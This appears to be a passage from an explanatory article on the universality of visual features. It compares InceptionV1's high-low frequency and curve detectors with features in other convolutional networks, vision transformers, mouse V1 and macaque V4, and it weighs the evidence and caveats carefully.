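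*High-Low Frequency Detectors* has a more detailed comparison, which looks for both the detectors and the fine-texture (HF) and coarse-texture (LF) factors behind them.

| Network | Layer with the detectors | Depth in the network | HF and LF factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | found |
| AlexNet | second convolution | 29% | found |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | found |
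| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | not reported |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | not reported | found |

The matches are individual neurons, not mixtures chosen to imitate the InceptionV1 detectors, and in each network they form a family that covers all orientations. A copy of AlexNet trained on photographs of places also has candidates for three orientations.

The depths are similar, but they depend on how one counts layers. The researchers calculated depth by dividing a layer's index by the total number of layers. Mixed3a is the fourth of 12 layers if each mixed layer counts as one, which gives 33%. If the bottleneck and the larger convolution after it count separately, mixed3a ends at the fifth of 21 layers, or 24%. AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so moving the detectors by one layer would change their depth by 12.5 percentage points. The figures better support placing the detectors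 in roughly the first third of the network than at a precise depth.

The factors are the best evidence that the networks share a circuit. In all three of the other networks, one NMF factor prefers fine textures and the other coarse ones, and their spatial patterns are near opposites. Neither result was guaranteed, although getting two components from NMF is unremarkable. The comparison covers only one step, from one layer to the next, so it doesn't show that the networks build the two texture factors in the same way.

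### Vision transformers

All these networks are convolutional, which might explain their shared features. Vision transformers instead cut the image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. Every layer updates these lists, called the residual stream, with information from other patches.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examined three vision transformers: one trained to classify photographs; CLIP, trained on captioned images; and DINOv2, trained on images alone. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer, keeping only the strongest features for each patch, and labelled about 6,600 of the features by hand. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than the transformers' neurons.

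The second layer of the classifier contained curve detectors. The researchers tested them with drawn curves, as the Circuits researchers had tested InceptionV1. Each feature responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. This is fairly good evidence that the same feature exists in a very different architecture. However, the transformer's curve detectors are directions that an autoencoder found, whereas InceptionV1's are single neurons.

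The researchers then traced what activates a detector for the upper half of a curve. They estimated the importance of a connection from feature u to a later feature d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the activation they wanted to explain and u′ is the median value of u across the dataset. If u is 3 above its median, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 2 to m, the connection has an importance of 3. The most important connections led from colour contrasts to a line detector, then to a curve detector, and finally to the more complex one. InceptionV1 builds its curves in much the same order.

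This is limited evidence for a shared circuit. To keep the diagrams readable, the researchers averaged each feature over all the patches, which removes the spatial arrangement of the connections. In InceptionV1, the arrangement of the smaller curves explains most of how the network detects curves. The transformer may use a similar arrangement, but the averaged circuit can't show whether it does. The researchers used 1,500 photographs to test how well their circuits explain the network, but the circuits they tested led to class labels, not to curves.

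The transformers also have early features without an obvious counterpart in InceptionV1. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners, but only those that fit inside a single patch. Other features respond to a particular row, column or patch of the image, whatever it contains. Neither kind of feature would be very useful in a convolutional layer, which applies the same filter everywhere.

### Two-part receptive fields in mice

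Some neuroscientists had suggested to Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors, first found in artificial networks, might later be found in animals. Olah and colleagues thought a successful prediction like this would be extremely strong evidence for universality. A study of mice has since come close to confirming the prediction.

Ding and colleagues showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs while recording from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input. They used two-photon calcium imaging, in which a laser microscope measures light from a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. They then trained a small convolutional network, known as a digital twin, to predict each neuron's response to new images. For 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 after a correction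 for noise.

The researchers used the digital twin to make feature visualizations for real neurons. For each neuron, they found the image with the highest predicted response. They also made 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of that predicted response. The next day, they showed both kinds of image to the same mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image. Most of these neurons came from a group predicted to tolerate a lot of variation, but a further test on randomly chosen neurons gave similar results.

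For many neurons, the images had the same pattern in one part of the receptive field and varied in the other, which could contain any crop of a certain texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. To test this, they combined the fixed pattern with random crops of the texture, which produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. Random crops of a texture across the whole receptive field produced only 31%. In about 77% of 1,200 neurons, the variable part was tuned to finer detail than the fixed part.

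The researchers also looked for a link to object boundaries. They took the outlines of birds from labelled photographs and filled the bird and the background with gratings. The best image for 99.1% of the neurons contained a boundary. For 39.2%, the two sides differed only in spatial frequency, for 21.6% only in orientation, and for 38.3% in both. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating without a boundary. This experiment used the digital twins, not live mice, so its results depend on the models being accurate for images unlike their training photographs.

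In the University of Göttingen's announcement of the study, Andreas Tolias contrasted these neurons with classic simple and complex cells, which respond to edges in brightness. The neurons in the study resemble high-low frequency detectors. Both respond to a fine texture beside something coarser, and both may help separate an object from its background.

The mouse neurons and high-low frequency detectors also behave similarly when one side of the image has the wrong content. Leaving the fixed part blank reduced the mouse neurons' responses to 74% of baseline, and filling it with random pieces of photographs reduced them to 55%, although the baselines differ slightly. A high-low frequency detector should likewise respond less to a blank area than to a coarse texture on its coarse side, and even less to a fine texture there.

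However, the mouse neurons tolerate shifts on one side only and need a particular pattern on the other. In InceptionV1, general texture detectors supply both sides, so both should tolerate changes in the exact pattern. Running Ding and colleagues' procedure on the 15 detectors in mixed3a would show whether one half of their preferred images also stays fixed.

Ding and colleagues have become more cautious about the comparison. The abstract of their preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), suggested that "universal visual representations" govern biological and artificial systems. The abstract of the 2026 article drops this statement, and its discussion suggests only that the feature may be common to both. The study wasn't designed to test a prediction from InceptionV1, but it wasn't entirely separate from that work either, since Olah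 and colleagues had thanked Sophia Sanborn, one of the study's authors, for discussing connections with neuroscience. This link matters less than it would in a study with hand-drawn stimuli, because the optimization wasn't set up to find differences in frequency.

The study also offers a little evidence about wiring. Ding and colleagues examined 706 connected pairs of neurons in a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse's visual cortex with a detailed map of its connections. The receiving neuron generally tolerated more variation than the sending neuron. On an index where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1, the average increase was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for pairs that lay close enough to connect but didn't. Tolerance also increases from layer to layer in InceptionV1, but the difference between connected and unconnected pairs in the mouse is small.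 The connected pairs came from only 19 sending neurons, too few to show whether separate groups for fine and coarse textures feed the two-part neurons.

### Curves in the macaque brain

Neuroscientists knew about curve-selective cells in monkeys long before anyone examined InceptionV1. Many of these cells are in V4, an intermediate visual area. In *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4*, Jiang, Andolina and colleagues (2021) used two-photon imaging to record 535 V4 neurons in two awake macaques as the monkeys viewed bars, corners and smooth curves at different orientations. Most neurons that preferred curves or corners were also selective for orientation, as InceptionV1's curve detectors are.

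Jiang and colleagues found that V4 neurons with a strong preference for smooth curves responded only weakly to shapes made of three straight segments, even though these closely resembled a curve. InceptionV1's curve detectors also respond more as a corner becomes rounder. However, they still respond somewhat to straight edges, whereas the most selective V4 neurons, those that strongly preferred either curves or corners, tended to respond very weakly to single bars. The V4 neurons may therefore require more of the complete shape.

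Curve neurons in V4 also lie close together. Jiang and colleagues found separate patches for curves and corners, and two earlier studies that used other stimuli and imaging methods also found patches for curves. In *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* (2020), Tang, Song and colleagues reported patches less than a millimetre across, though neighbouring neurons within them preferred quite different shapes. *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* (2020) used curved gratings and found curve patches in three hemispheres of two anaesthetized animals. A convolutional layer has no such physical layout, although InceptionV1's branches also group some related neurons.

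None of these experiments traced the inputs of a V4 curve neuron, so they support the claim that brains and networks share a feature, but not that they share a circuit.

### Features that suppress

Inhibition is essential to many of InceptionV1's circuits. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) investigates what suppresses neurons in the brain. The researchers recorded 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4 with silicon probes and built models of them, called digital twins. They kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose responses the models predicted well, then used the models to calculate each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs.

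About 71% of the remaining V1 neurons and 82% of those in V4 had graded responses, often both above and below their usual firing rate. The images that most suppressed such a neuron resembled one another about as much as the images that most excited it. Karantzas and colleagues conclude that many neurons are selective for two features, one that excites them and one that suppresses them. They found the same pattern in three visual areas of the mouse.

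An InceptionV1 neuron can signal suppression only if it would otherwise be active. The black and white neurons of mixed3a, which colour seems to suppress, are probably the closest match.

A simulated simple cell responds least to its preferred pattern with light and dark reversed, as a conv2d0 neuron does before its ReLU. But the images that suppressed real V1 neurons also differed from the preferred ones in orientation, spatial frequency or texture. InceptionV1's curve detectors are inhibited mainly by curves facing the opposite way, whereas Karantzas and colleagues saw no consistent relationship between what excited a cortical neuron and what suppressed it. They also didn't determine which connections cause the suppression, so their study doesn't show that cortex and InceptionV1 use inhibition in the same way.

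### Reasons the matches could mislead

Most of the networks in these comparisons were trained on ImageNet or similar photographs, so shared features may reflect the habits of photographers as much as any general principle of vision. This concern applies especially to high-low frequency detectors, because a sharp subject against a blurred background is partly a product of camera lenses. A network trained on photographs of places is only a partial control, since its images also come from cameras. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* accepts that an artificial dataset might not produce the detectors. Training the same network on computer-generated scenes that are in focus everywhere would show how much the detectors depend on blur.

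The mouse results count against the strongest form of this objection, since mice don't learn to see from photographs. However, digital twins can reintroduce the problem. For V4, Karantzas and colleagues used a fixed image classifier and learned only how to combine its features to predict each neuron's responses. A model built this way can easily make a brain look more like a classifier than it is. They checked their preferred images with a second model with a different architecture, trained only on the recordings, and its predictions agreed on which images were extreme. Ding and colleagues also trained their models on recordings, and they showed the images to the mice, which was a stronger check.

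Researchers may also find matches because they look for them. The Circuits researchers started with InceptionV1's families and searched other networks for counterparts, which can reveal shared features but not how many are unshared. The V4 experiments similarly used bars, corners and curves because neuroscientists already expected those shapes to matter. Entezari and Bair's discovery of blur-boundary neurons in AlexNet is more convincing because it began with monkeys rather than InceptionV1. A fairer survey would have people who don't know the InceptionV1 families describe a random sample of neurons in a new network, and then count how many have no match.

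Two systems may work by different mechanisms even when their activity matches very closely. A digital twin, like the handwritten curve detectors, can approximate a neuron's responses without having the same connections.

### Do networks share the limits of human vision?

If networks and people learn similar features from similar scenes, they might also find the same patterns hard to see. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, tested this with 45 recent vision models. They showed each model pairs of images, such as a faint Gabor pattern and a plain grey field, and measured the difference between its outputs as

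S = (1/π) · arccos( F_T · F_R / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖) )

where F_T and F_R are the model's outputs for the two images, each written as one long list. S is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 0.5 when they are perpendicular. If a model had human sensitivity, patterns that people can only just detect should all give about the same small value of S.

None of the models matched how human sensitivity varies with spatial frequency. People are most sensitive to patterns of about 2 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle and less sensitive to coarser and finer ones. Some models, including DINOv2, also peaked at intermediate frequencies, but others were irregular. The models agreed best with people on contrast masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Across the nine tests, DINOv2 was the most similar to human vision.

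The result is evidence against a general claim that networks see as people do, but it is much weaker evidence about individual features. Human sensitivity to fine patterns falls partly because of the eye's optics and the spacing of its light-sensitive cells, which the models don't have. Cai and colleagues also had to choose how many pixels correspond to one degree of visual angle, and another choice would shift the models' curves along the frequency axis. They compared the outputs of whole image encoders, so a model could contain ordinary Gabor filters and curve detectors and still fail the test because of its later layers. Applying the same measure to each of InceptionV1's first five layers would show where any resemblance to human sensitivity appears or disappears.
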